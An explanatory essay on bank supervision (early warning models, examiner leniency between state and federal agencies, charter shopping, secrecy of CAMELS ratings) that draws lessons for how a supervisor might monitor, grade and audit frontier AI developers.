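Two or more years before a bank fails, the public figures predict the failure better than the ratings do, mainly because the ratings barely reflect loan growth. Banks whose loans had grown fastest over the previous three years were the most likely to fail in the next five, but Correia and colleagues found that these banks' ratings were only slightly worse than other banks'. From 2000 to 2007, while credit was growing unusually fast, the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed low.

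Examiners may have shared the bankers' optimism, or they may have seen the risk but hesitated because restricting a growing bank that turns out to be sound is costly and unpopular. The data don't show which explanation is right, but either is awkward for those who defend examiners' judgement on the grounds that examiners see trouble before it appears in the financial results. In this sample, a simple public number gave an earlier warning than the composite rating.

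### What examiners did in 2022

Credit losses build up slowly, so it is difficult to say when an examiner should have noticed them, but the rise in interest rates in 2022 had a clear starting date. In *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, Gopalan and Granja (2023) studied the confidential ratings of all commercial banks from late 2020 to early 2023, when examiners inspected about 750 banks a quarter. They measured each bank's exposure to rising rates partly by the share of its government and mortgage bonds that had more than 15 years left until they matured or their interest rates reset.

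Until the second quarter of 2022, examiners lowered the sensitivity grade of about 6% of the banks they inspected, regardless of the banks' exposure. After that, they lowered it at about 16% of the most exposed fifth of banks and 8% of the least exposed fifth. Examiners therefore noticed the danger only after the Federal Reserve had started raising rates and bond prices had fallen, although public reports had already shown the exposures. The study is better evidence that examiners act on public figures than that they have information beyond those figures.

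Examiners also missed some of the danger. They were no more likely to downgrade banks that relied heavily on uninsured deposits. During 2022 they reacted to losses on bonds that a bank might sell, which appear on its balance sheet. They began to react to losses on bonds that a bank had promised to hold to maturity, which are left off the balance sheet, only in the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

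Exposed banks were also no more likely to receive a lower management or composite grade. Most legal consequences depend on those two grades, so many downgrades in liquidity or sensitivity had little legal effect on the bank. Banks that received a lower liquidity or sensitivity grade reduced the share of long-term bonds in their portfolios by about one percentage point within three quarters, from an average of around 20%. But they had begun moving money from bonds into cash in the quarter before the downgrade, so Gopalan and Granja caution that these banks might have reduced their long-term bonds anyway.

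### How an off-site model works

An off-site model estimates a bank's risk from its regular financial reports, without a visit. American supervisors have used computers for this since 1975. Every insured bank files a quarterly report of its balance sheet and income, known as the call report. Analysts use it to calculate ratios such as capital to assets or overdue loans to assets. They then use regression, a statistical method, to choose a weight for each ratio so that the weighted sum best separates past banks that got into trouble from those that did not.

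To make a forecast, they apply the weights to the latest reports:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (first ratio) + *b*₂ × (second ratio) + …

In a probit regression, a common type of model, the probability of trouble is the share of the area under a standard normal curve that lies below the bank's score. A score of −2 gives a probability of about 2%, and a score of −1 gives about 16%. Analysts put the banks with the highest probabilities on a watch list, and staff look into each one. According to *Early warning models for bank supervision*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, staff may bring forward a bank's next examination or assign more experienced or specialised examiners.

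In the 1990s, the Federal Reserve's System for Estimating Examination Ratings (SEER) had two parts. One estimated the probability that a bank would fail, or nearly run out of capital, within two years. The other estimated the composite rating that examiners would give the bank if they visited now. *Could a CAMELS Downgrade Model Improve Off-Site Surveillance?* (Gilbert, Meyer and Vaughan, 2002) explains that the Federal Reserve could re-estimate the rating model every quarter because examiners were always producing new ratings. It had last estimated the failure model's weights on data ending in 1991, because too few banks had failed since. The FDIC's model, SCOR (Statistical CAMELS Off-site Rating), resembles SEER's rating model. It estimates the probability that examiners would downgrade a bank now rated 1 or 2 to a 3 or worse.

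Gilbert and his co-authors built a third kind of model, which estimates the chance that a bank rated 1 or 2 will fall to 3 or worse within two years. Such downgrades remained common when failures were rare, with 126 downgrades in 1996. They tested the three models on downgrades from 1992 to 1998, using an error score that averages 50 for a random list and is 0 for a perfect one. Their model scored 19.6 and SEER's failure model scored 23.2. They concluded that the new model added little in calm years but might help early in a recession, when downgrades rise before failures do.

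The Federal Reserve later replaced SEER, and in 2019 it introduced Bank Exams Tailored to Risk, which uses financial data to decide how closely examiners should look at each part of a bank. The FDIC kept SCOR for many years. Neither agency publishes its current models in full, so it is uncertain how closely they resemble the versions researchers have tested. Later research has tended to forecast ratings instead of failures. For example, *Forecasting High-Risk Composite CAMELS Ratings* (Gaul, Jones and Uysal, 2019) tests five statistical-learning models for predicting composite ratings of 3 or worse between 1984 and 2015.

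### What the management grade adds

The downgrade model also provides some of the best evidence on the management grade. It includes ten financial ratios, the bank's size and, from the last examination, whether the composite was a 2 and whether the management grade was worse than the composite. A management grade worse than the composite means examiners distrusted the managers before problems showed in the bank's overall condition.

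Alder Ford illustrates the effect of that second fact. Suppose the bank has a composite of 2, with business loans at 10% of its assets, home loans at 20%, bonds at 18% and large time deposits at 8%, and no foreclosed property. The table applies the published weights from two of the model's six regressions.

| Weights estimated on downgrades in | Chance of a downgrade if management is 2 | Chance of a downgrade if management is 3 |
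|---|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 13% | 27% |
| 1995–96 | 0.4% | 1.6% |

A 3 for management doubles the estimated risk in the first row and quadruples it in the second. The management variable was statistically significant in all six regressions, even after controlling for the financial ratios. These results support the defenders of the management grade more directly than any single bank's history can.

It does not settle the dispute, however. The model predicts examiners' later grades, not failures. An examiner who reads a predecessor's doubts about the managers may be more inclined to lower the composite, so the management grade may help cause the downgrades it predicts. The variable also includes banks with a 2 for management and a composite of 1, which the proposed threshold of material financial risk would not affect. Nobody appears to have tested whether a 3 for management predicts failure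 when the other grades are good, although the agencies have the records to do so.

The estimates differ more between rows than between columns. Alder Ford's figures are identical, but the older weights make its estimated risk more than thirty times higher. In 1990 examiners downgraded 12% of the banks rated 2, compared with about 2% in 1995. The weight on size went from slightly raising the estimated risk to strongly lowering it. Such a model is therefore more useful for ranking banks in the same quarter than for estimating any one bank's risk. According to *Are Early Warning Models Still Useful Tools for Bank Supervisors?*, earlier studies had not thoroughly examined how accuracy changes as a model ages.

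### How quickly a rating goes stale

A model can produce a new estimate every quarter, while a rating stays the same until the next examination. Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther measured how this difference affects the prediction of failures in *Financial Industry Studies*, a journal of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Moore, Cole and Gunther, 1995). They built a model from seven ratios, with weights based on failures between 1986 and 1988, and applied it to reports from the end of 1987. They then followed 9,880 banks for two years from April 1988, and 244 of them failed. For each group of banks in the table, they flagged the 10% with the worst ratings and, separately, the 10% that the model ranked as riskiest.

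| Date of the figures behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any time in 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Ratings predicted failures as well as the model for about six months, then less well. The comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy, since some of the reports it used included corrections that examiners had demanded. The late 1980s were also unusually turbulent, and Cole and Gunther expected ratings to stay useful longer in calm years. Their later journal article, *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998), again compares on-site and off-site monitoring.

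The age of ratings seems to have mattered less since then. When Correia and colleagues repeated their tests using only examination dates, when ratings were new, the ratings did about as well against the public figures as in the original tests. Congress had meanwhile made regular examinations compulsory, and supervisors visit weak banks more often, on average every 177 days in the year before failure. In the 1995 study, a fifth of the banks had ratings based on figures at least a year old. In 2026 the agencies extended a longer examination cycle to more small banks, which makes the quarterly reports more important for those banks.

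### Why most flagged banks survive

Even ratings that rank banks almost perfectly produce mostly false alarms, because bank failures are so rare. In the 2000–2023 sample, an average of 0.29% of banks failed within a year, which is 29 out of 10,000. In a group that size, a model based on ratings can catch about 75% of the failures while wrongly flagging less than 1% of the other banks (fewer than 100), or close to 90% while wrongly flagging about 5% (about 500).

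| | Strict cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Failing banks flagged | 22 of 29 | 26 of 29 |
| Surviving banks flagged | 100 of 9,971 | 499 of 9,971 |
| Share of flagged banks that fail | 18% | 5% |

About four in five banks flagged at the strict cut-off survive, as do 19 in 20 of those flagged at the loose one. The model is equally accurate in a calm year when only 3 of the 10,000 banks fail, but only about 2% of the banks flagged at the strict cut-off would fail that year.

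The loose cut-off finds four more failing banks and adds about 400 needless reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much early visits reduce losses. The FDIC loses an average of 23 cents per dollar of a failed bank's assets. If the four extra banks had $300 million in assets each, their failures would cost it about $276 million. If early visits saved a tenth of that, the extra reviews would pay for themselves only if each cost less than about $69,000. Supervisors seldom have the figures to make this calculation properly, so Gilbert and colleagues compared their models without it.

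A flag is therefore better grounds for examining a bank than for penalizing it, because an early examination of a sound bank only wastes some time, while a wrong downgrade can raise its deposit insurance premium and stop a merger. Some flagged banks survive because the examination led them to fix the problem, so they should not be counted as false alarms.

### What could be monitored at an AI developer

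An AI developer's yearly grade could soon be out of date, so a supervisor would need to monitor the developer between examinations. The table lists five things the supervisor could track, with an illustrative trigger for each.

| Indicator | Possible trigger for a closer look | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | One serious incident, or three similar minor ones in a quarter | A developer that searches harder will find and report more |
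| Security events | Any unauthorised access to systems that hold model weights | The most skilled intruders may go unnoticed |
| Evaluation results | A model comes close to a danger threshold in the developer's own framework | Tests can miss an ability, and the developer may change the tests |
| Growth in computing power | A training run three times larger than any at the last examination | A developer may have strengthened its controls first |
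| Departures of safety staff | A fifth of a safety team leaves within six months | Small teams lose people for ordinary reasons |

Of these, incident reports are the closest to existing practice. California law already requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. But a developer that reports no incidents may be safer than one that reports twelve, or it may not be looking for incidents. To compare developers, the supervisor has to know how each one detects incidents, and that requires a visit.

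Computing power is easier to measure, and the evidence on loan growth suggests it deserves attention. Fast loan growth strained banks' controls years before their ratings reflected it, and a developer that triples the size of its training runs may likewise outgrow safeguards that examiners approved. No study has linked growth in computing power to safety failures, so this is only an analogy. Growth should also prompt examiners to check whether controls have kept up, rather than count as a fault.

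Safety teams lose few people in any six months, so chance strongly affects the number of departures. If a team has 30 members and 15% leave in a normal year, there is about a 2% chance that six or more will leave in a given six months by chance alone. Across a dozen developers, a warning triggered by six departures would cause about one false alarm every two years, which a supervisor could easily handle. Lowering the trigger to two departures would set it off in most six-month periods.

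Supervisors would also need to verify the figures that developers report. Banks revise their reports after examiners arrive, and the weakest banks revise them the most. If no one checked, a developer in trouble would have the strongest reason to report reassuring numbers. Examiners can use remote monitoring to decide when to visit, but the monitoring depends on those visits to keep the figures accurate.

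### Simple triggers instead of a model

Nobody could yet turn these indicators into a model like SEER. Only about a dozen companies train frontier models, and few of them have had failures serious enough to count. The 1995 bank model used data from thousands of banks at a time when many were failing, and Cole and Gunther warned that the method works only when failures are frequent.

Suppose one of twelve developers has a disaster, and researchers look back at 20 indicators that are unrelated to each other and to the disaster. The chance that this developer ranks worst on at least one of them is 1 − (11/12)²⁰, or about 82%. In a regression, that coincidence would look like a warning sign. Having no disasters wouldn't help much either. If twelve developers went four years without one, the record would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of up to 6% for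 each, about twenty times the average failure rate in the bank sample.

It's also harder to say what a model for AI developers should predict. A bank failure is a legal event with a date, recorded on an official list. An AI developer could fail by losing its weights, releasing a dangerous model or ignoring its own framework, and each might have different warning signs. Researchers have hundreds of bank failures to study, but according to *Beyond CAMELS ratios*, models fitted to one wave of failures predict another poorly when the cause changes, such as from the credit losses after 2008 to the interest-rate losses of 2023.

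Supervisors could study less serious events, as Gilbert and his co-authors did when they used downgrades in place of failures. Contained intrusions and safeguards that users bypassed will be more common than disasters. If supervisors recorded them the same way at every developer from the beginning, researchers could at least build a model later. But they would have to show that these events precede serious harm, and they can't do that until some serious harm has occurred.

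Fixed triggers don't need the record of past trouble that statistical models do. Bank supervisors use them alongside their models in the form of screens, which are simple combinations of ratios that have predicted trouble before. Gilbert and colleagues found screens less accurate than regressions, but supervisors can add a screen as soon as a new danger appears, while they can't add the danger to a model until it has caused enough trouble to measure. American nuclear regulators also use set thresholds to decide when a reactor needs more inspection. For an AI developer, a useful trigger could be an incident, a late report or the start of an unusually large training run.

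False alarms would be manageable because there are so few developers. If a supervisor checked five indicators every month at each of twelve developers, and each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would conduct 36 needless reviews a year, or three per developer. At the same rate, thousands of banks would generate more reviews than examiners could handle. Bank supervisors need a watch list mainly because they have too many banks to watch closely. A supervisor with a dozen developers could keep a team at each one, as bank supervisors do at the largest banks, and use the alarms to decide what the team should examine next.

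A trigger should not lower the rating by itself. If three reported incidents automatically changed a rating from 2 to 3, a developer that had already reported two would have a strong reason to classify the next one as something else.

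## Uneven strictness between supervisors and the search for lenient ones

A firm can improve its grade without becoming safer by finding a more lenient grader, just as a developer can by reclassifying an incident. Ortiz and Lund disagreed about Alder Ford, but neither was stricter on everything. If one agency's examiners are consistently stricter than another's, however, a bank's grade depends partly on which agency supervises it, and American banks have some freedom to change agencies.

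### How a charter decides who grades a bank

The OCC alone grades national banks, while a state-chartered bank is graded by both its state's banking department and a federal agency. Congress passed the Riegle Act of 1994 to spare state-chartered banks two examinations a year. The act lets a federal agency accept a state's examination in place of its own. The two agencies then take turns, but only for banks with a composite rating of 1 or 2. In the years after the act, the FDIC and the states jointly examined banks with more than $250 million in assets, which would have included a bank like Alder Ford.

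Whalen (2002) noted in a paper for the OCC that a bank's managers can apply to change its charter at any time. The new supervisor has to approve the change. A national bank that takes a state charter is rated by two new supervisors instead of the OCC. A state bank that joins or leaves the Federal Reserve System keeps its state examiners and changes only its federal ones.

### Two graders for the same bank

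*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares the grades that state and federal examiners gave the same banks, using about 45,000 examinations of 6,600 banks between 1996 and 2010. Comparing two agencies' average grades would not show which one is stricter, because they supervise different banks and the banks chose their charters. The study instead uses a schedule, fixed in advance, that sends state and federal examiners to the same bank in turn, so the bank's condition does not determine who arrives. If both applied the same standard, they would lower grades about equally often over thousands of examinations.

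| Change in the composite | Number | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 5,946 | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 2,730 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 2,951 | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners made about 1.6 times as many downgrades as state examiners, and 2.2 times as many downgrades to a 3 or worse. State examiners then reversed some of this by upgrading more often. On average, the federal composite was about 0.095 points worse, as if roughly one bank in ten received a grade one step worse only because it was the federal agency's turn to examine it. The gap appeared in all six components. It was widest for management, at 0.12 points, and narrowest for liquidity, at 0.06, which supports the view that management leaves examiners the most discretion.

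Two of the first draft's four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2012) objected to the draft, arguing that state and federal examiners attend many of the same meetings and agree on joint ratings, so nobody can attribute a grade to one agency. But such cooperation would hide a difference between the agencies rather than create one. The gap in ratings also remained when Agarwal and his co-authors left out the larger banks that the FDIC and the states examine jointly.

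CSBS's stronger objection was that the study assumed the harsher grade was right. A state examiner who knows the local economy may be right to give a 2 where a federal examiner would give a 3.

### Whether the stricter grade was the better one

To answer that objection, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. In states where the gap was wider, more banks failed, more became problem banks, and the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at larger discounts. They also estimated that a bank was 40% more likely to become a problem bank if the past gap between its federal and state grades was one standard deviation wider.

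These are correlations, and according to the study, a causal reading would need further assumptions. In a regression with four state-level measures of trouble, the link with bank failures disappeared, while the links with problem banks and asset sales remained. Problem banks are a weak test, because the agencies' own ratings determine which banks count as problems. A wide gap may also occur at banks where federal examiners noticed real trouble first, in which case leniency did not cause the trouble.

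The study's comparison of banks before and after rotation began is more persuasive. Once state banks stopped facing both agencies at every examination, their composite ratings improved by about 0.08 points relative to similar national banks and savings institutions, and they reported fewer bad loans. Seeing federal examiners half as often probably did not make the banks sounder, so some of the improvement likely reflects lighter scrutiny.

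Federal supervisors were not always strict. In November 2008, while the FDIC was considering a rescue of Citigroup, the group's liquidity still had a rating of 3. According to FDIC minutes quoted by CSBS, the Comptroller of the Currency explained that the rating was based on the bank's expected condition after the rescue. The FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, replied that her agency did not rate other banks' liquidity that way.

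Newer work has tended to build on the state-federal gap rather than challenge it. In slides from February 2026, Correia and colleagues start from the finding that state supervisors are more lenient, and use the rotation to study the effects of strict supervision early in the 2008 crisis. But the original data end in 2010, so the size of today's gap is uncertain.

### Four causes of unequal grades

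Two agencies may differ in strictness because one sympathises with the local economy, their examiners differ in skill, one depends on fees from the banks it grades, or banks move to the more lenient agency. The evidence is strongest for local sympathy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, its examiners' leniency relative to federal examiners grew by about half. A downgrade in a recession can reduce jobs and lending in the state, but that is also when weak banks most need correcting.

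The evidence on skill is more mixed. States with more experienced examiners were slightly stricter, but states with larger budgets or more examiners per bank were not. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in finance were also stricter. Agarwal and colleagues took this as a sign of ability, and as evidence against the "revolving door", the suspicion that examiners go easy on future employers. But if both effects exist, this single figure shows only that ability outweighed favouritism. In a January 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states, a charge that CSBS called insulting, but the abstract of the published *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) reports no support for regulators' self-interest as a cause.

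Some disagreement between examiners comes from private information rather than bias or incompetence. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in slides titled *Supervision as Information Production*, predict the ratings of bank holding companies from public data with 70 to 80% accuracy and study the cases where examiners depart from the prediction. Examiners based farther from a bank depart less from the prediction, which the researchers attribute to those examiners having less private information. A state examiner who lives near the bank may therefore have good as well as bad reasons for an unusual rating.

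The effect of fees is hard to measure. States charge banks for examinations and the Federal Reserve does not, but Agarwal and his co-authors had no data on the fees. They used bank size instead, because larger banks pay more, and found that the gap was about 30% wider for banks one standard deviation larger. Larger banks also employ more local people and are harder to examine, so the result fits three of the four causes. The size of the fees does show how strong the temptation to be lenient could be. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) reports that the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan took a state charter after a 1995 merger. New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue when Chase Manhattan's successor, J.P. Morgan Chase, returned to a national charter in 2004.

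### Do ratings improve after a switch?

Banks changed their primary federal regulator 2,298 times between 1977 and 2003, and about one switch in three followed a merger. Managers said they switched for wider powers, lower compliance costs and easier expansion across the country. Excluding switches that followed mergers, Rosen found that return on assets rose by about a tenth of its earlier average, compared with similar banks, between the year before a switch and five years after. The whole gain came from switches made after 1991. Banks that switched also held less equity, but they were no more likely to fail. He therefore concluded that competition between agencies had been beneficial, though he did not measure ratings.

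*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) finds evidence that switching to either a state or a national charter substantially improved a bank's ratings. The raw figures misleadingly suggest the opposite. Among state banks rated 1, 82% of those that remained state banks kept the 1, against 42% of those that took a national charter. But banks that switch may already be expanding or heading for trouble, so Rezende used differences in the fees that chartering agencies charge, which give a bank a reason to switch that has little to do with its condition.

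Rezende also found that banks that had switched supervisors failed more often than other banks with the same rating. If the new supervisor grades generously, its 2 rating includes riskier banks than the old supervisor's did. This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Rosen's, because he compared switchers with similar banks regardless of rating, but it makes his conclusion less reassuring.

Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, became a savings institution in 2007, which moved it to the Office of Thrift Supervision. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, which Agarwal et al. cite, the OCC had been examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely and the Federal Reserve had criticised one of its riskier types of mortgage.

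In July 2009 the FFIEC said that a bank should convert only for legitimate business reasons, and that agencies should not entertain applications from banks facing serious enforcement action. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set a similar limit. A bank generally cannot convert between a national and a state charter while it is under a formal enforcement order, or a memorandum of understanding about a significant supervisory matter, unless the new supervisor proposes a plan for fixing the problem and the old one does not object within 30 days.

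These rules stop a bank from escaping a punishment it has already received, but they do not stop a bank with a composite of 2 from switching because it expects a 3 next year. Most switches since the financial crisis have been by small banks leaving the OCC for a state charter, according to a 2019 Richmond Fed article. A law professor quoted in the article thinks small banks like the states' closer and more customised treatment. Easier access to officials is a real benefit, but a bank that wanted an easier grade would probably submit much the same application.

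### Who chooses and pays an AI evaluator

AI developers have more freedom than banks because they can decide whether to be examined at all. CNBC reports that Anthropic is bringing in staff from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and paying for the work itself. Anthropic says it chose this arrangement because of urgency and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

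METR does not accept payment for assessing risks, but it depends on developers in another way, because companies including OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and free use of them. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR therefore does not rely on developers' fees, but a developer that dislikes one report can decline to cooperate with the next. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was informal, took place under a non-disclosure agreement and should not count as an audit.

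Access also depends on employees being willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people over what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which cover verification organisations and the registry of evaluators. A licence or a registry entry can show that an auditor is qualified, but it does not settle who picks a developer's auditor or who pays. Those two terms matter most in judging how independent an audit will be under the California laws or Illinois' SB 315. Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom designed the verification model, told CNBC that without government oversight such bodies might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers' business. His worry assumes that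 developers will be the customers. If they can also choose among several licensed bodies, they will be able to shop for a lenient one as a bank can shop for a charter, but unlike a bank they will not need approval from a new state or federal supervisor to switch.

### What rotation, random assignment or a single rater would cure

| Cause of unequal grades | Fixed rotation | Random assignment | One public rater |
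|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Little help if the developer still pays | A developer cannot reward one auditor with more work, but it still pays all of them | Cured only if the developer must pay a set levy or taxpayers fund the work |
| Local sympathy | Reduced if one of the raters is based elsewhere | Reduced if some raters are based elsewhere | Not cured, and no second opinion would reveal it |
| Unequal skill | Easier to notice | Easier to notice | Ends differences between agencies, but not between teams |
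| Choice of grader | Cured if the schedule is compulsory | Cured | Cured unless the developer can move abroad |

When supervisors rotate on a predictable schedule, banks can prepare for their visits. Some banks knew when federal examiners were due and began adjusting their reported profits and bad loans in the two quarters before the visit. An AI developer could likewise postpone a risky training run until the stricter team had left, so teams should be assigned at random and their visits should be unannounced.

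Random assignment would not soon reveal which rater was lenient, because there are so few developers. Suppose AI grades varied as much as bank grades and one of two raters was stricter by the same 0.095 points. It would take about 330 gradings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With twelve developers each graded once a year, that would take 28 years.

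A single public rater would end the search for a lenient one, and a compulsory levy would remove developers' power over the rater's income. Without the levy, one customer could matter even more than Chase did to New York, since twelve developers paying equal fees would each provide 8% of the rater's revenue, and the largest would probably pay much more. The rater would still have trouble matching developers' expertise. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands, and a team that cannot follow a developer's explanation may give that developer a better grade than it deserves. A government that counts on AI for growth may also go easy on developers, as the states did on banks when unemployment was high.

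Rosen points out that a bank can switch supervisors to escape an examiner whose judgement is out of line. An AI developer with only one possible rater could not do this, so it would need a reliable way to appeal.

Two teams from the single rater could each grade the same developer from the same evidence, without seeing the other's result until both had finished. CSBS and the economists it criticised agreed that simultaneous, independent examinations would be the ideal test of whether graders differ. Doing this at thousands of banks would bring back the duplicated visits that Congress wanted to end in 1994, but for twelve developers it would mean twelve extra gradings a year.

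## Whether ratings should stay confidential

American law keeps each bank's ratings secret, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether one supervisor is more lenient than another. Supervisors defend the secrecy with claims about how depositors, bankers and examiners would behave if the ratings became public, and researchers have tested some of these claims.

### What the law forbids

Officials call ratings, examination reports and related records confidential supervisory information. According to Bergin and Stiroh, the agencies own this information, so a bank generally needs its supervisor's permission to share it and must be careful about how widely it circulates internally. Under the OCC's current rule, as described in a proposal to amend it (OCC, 2026), a national bank may show the information to its directors, staff, lawyers, auditors and some consultants when business requires it,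 but needs prior approval for most other disclosures. According to Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules*, a bank supervised by the FDIC must apply in writing and show good cause, and the agency answers within 20 working days.

The OCC's rule also includes a warning that unauthorised disclosure may be a crime under a federal law that protects government property. In August 2026 the agency proposed deleting the warning. It argued that only the Justice Department can prosecute, that recent court decisions cast doubt on whether the law covers such cases, and that the warning discouraged banks even from lawful disclosure. Without the warning, a bank that published its rating would still be breaking a regulation, and the OCC could fine it.

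A bank with listed shares also has to tell investors the facts that matter to them. This duty is compatible with secrecy because only the supervisor's opinion is secret, not the facts behind it. If Alder Ford were listed, it would have to report its overdue loans, but not Lund's rating of 3. The OCC's proposal makes the same distinction. The copy of a business plan that a bank gave its examiners would be confidential supervisory information, but the copy on the bank's own computer would not. Formal enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, are generally public, though Morgan Lewis notes that informal ones are not. Investors in a troubled bank may therefore not learn its supervisor's view until the supervisor issues a formal order.

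The ratings of the very largest banks are only partly secret, because every quarter the FDIC publishes the combined assets of all banks with a composite rating of 4 or 5. Brookings' *Why bank regulators should make their secret ratings public*, a comment letter to the agencies, points out that this total was $49 billion when each of the ten largest banks had more than $300 billion. If one of them had joined the list, the total would have risen at least sevenfold and analysts would soon have worked out which bank it was. Only one bank had assets between $80 billion and $90 billion, so it would also have been easy to identify. Below about $50 billion, there were enough banks of similar size to make identification difficult.

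### Runs, candour and early downgrades

The most familiar argument for secrecy is that publishing a bad grade would start a run. Depositors who might otherwise have stayed would all receive the same warning on the same day, and each would have to consider what the others would do. A bank that could have recovered might then fail because of its grade. If a published 4 led Alder Ford's lender to withdraw its credit line, the bank could be $60 million short of the money it needed to repay its uninsured depositors.

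Brookings answers with research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston on the American banking crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Troubled banks began to disclose more about themselves and about enforcement actions against them, and the research found that this did not destabilise them. The finding weakens the argument for confidentiality but does not refute it, because those banks' troubles were often known already and customers could not move money by phone within minutes. Silicon Valley Bank's ratings were secret, but it still suffered a one-day run after announcing a loss. The speed of that run is a good reason to expect that publishing a rating of 4 would be more dangerous now than in 1990. Brookings also argues that the government can now let a large bank fail safely, but in March 2023 the government guaranteed all deposits at two failed banks for fear that the runs would spread.

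Supervisors also say that secrecy makes conversations with bankers more candid. According to the OCC, bankers would be apprehensive about sharing information if the public might react badly to it, and examiners would find it harder to give the criticism that gets weaknesses fixed. Brookings replies that officials raised a similar objection in the 1990s to telling banks their own ratings, and that later research found no loss of supervisory effectiveness. That change was much smaller than publication, because in 1997 examiners began sharing component grades with boards that already knew a great deal about the findings. Examiners can also demand documents, so candour matters most for what nobody has written down, such as a manager's early doubts about a business line. No study cited on either side measures how much of this unwritten information bankers would stop sharing if ratings were published.

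The third argument is that examiners can lower a secret grade early, on a suspicion, because a mistake can be corrected without much harm to the bank, whereas they would wait for proof if the grade were public. This is sound, but examiners have made limited use of the freedom. Their ratings barely reflected fast loan growth before 2008, and they had not lowered Silicon Valley Bank's grade for market risk when it failed. Brookings adds that examiners already have to worry about a downgrade becoming public at the largest banks, where a downgrade to 4 would show up in the FDIC's published totals.

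The closest American test of public grades is the Community Reinvestment Act, whose ratings have been public since 1990. More than nine banks in ten pass, but this is weak evidence that examiners avoid giving bad grades in public, because 89% of the confidential composite ratings from 2000 to 2023 were also 1 or 2.

### Whether ratings tell investors anything new

Publishing ratings would be pointless if investors already knew what examiners know. DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998), in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, tested this with confidential OCC records. They first predicted the ratings of 1,079 national banks between 1986 and 1995 from seven public figures, including profits, overdue loans and leverage. The prediction was right about four times in five. They treated the difference between the actual and predicted ratings as the examiners' private information.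 If the predicted rating was 2.1 and examiners gave a 3, the 0.9 difference counted as bad news that only the examiners had.

They then looked at subordinated bonds issued by the 61 holding companies that owned these banks. Holders of these bonds are repaid after other creditors if a company fails, so they worry about failure much as examiners do. The researchers measured how much more interest the bonds paid than government bonds of the same maturity, and tested whether the private information predicted changes in that premium from 1989 to 1995.

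A typical increase in bad news from examinations (one standard deviation, about a quarter of a grade) was associated with a rise of 28 basis points in the premium during the same quarter, or 13% of the average premium. Bad news from examinations up to four months old also predicted further rises over the next nine months. Good news did not predict changes in the premium, probably because managers announce good news themselves. Earlier studies had mostly found that ratings add little to what investors know, but many used the raw rating, which mixes public and private information.

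One weakness of the method is that it counts anything the seven figures leave out as private information, even if investors could have found it elsewhere. Adding the company's bond rating and share price to the prediction made little difference, which is reassuring. The study also covers only large companies with traded bonds. DeYoung and colleagues suspect that examiners have even more private information about small banks, which fewer analysts follow. The published version, DeYoung (2001), *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices*, adds that investors also price in what supervisors are likely to do about the problem, though the 1998 draft had found almost no sign of this.

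In 2026, some commenters on the proposed CAMELS revision asked for composite ratings to become public after 90 or 180 days, according to Morgan Lewis. In the 1998 study, bad news predicted later changes in the bond premium only if it was less than 180 days old. A rating released after 90 days would therefore probably still have given bondholders new information. After 180 days they would mostly have known it already, and the release would mainly have helped people who wanted to check the supervisor. When the FFIEC announced the final text in December 2026, it promised more transparent ratings but did not mention publishing them.

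### The case for publication

The market-discipline argument for publishing ratings is that depositors, bondholders and shareholders would charge a badly run bank more, so its managers would fix the problem sooner. In the bond study, investors did charge more once they learned the bad news, but the study doesn't show that managers responded. Managers might also hide problems from examiners, which would make the ratings less informative.

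Accountability is a stronger reason to publish ratings. American Banker's *Make Camels Ratings Public Already*, an opinion piece, argues that publication would subject supervisors to the market discipline they demand of banks. A supervisor that gave a 2 to a bank six months before it failed would have to explain why. The OCC accepts part of this argument. It wrote in its proposal that the current rules hinder accountability because the public cannot see how it supervises banks. But it proposes only to stop withholding records that are at least 25 years old, unless it has good cause.

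Publication would also make favouritism easier to detect. Outsiders know about the dispute over Citigroup's liquidity rating in November 2008 only because FDIC minutes later became public. Under the OCC's proposal, its own records on Citigroup's main bank from that month would become available in 2033. The finding that state examiners were more lenient than federal ones relied on confidential data. However, researchers can find a general bias without knowing the banks' names, so the agencies could release old ratings with the names removed and keep most of the benefit. That would not work for the largest banks, which anyone could identify from their size.

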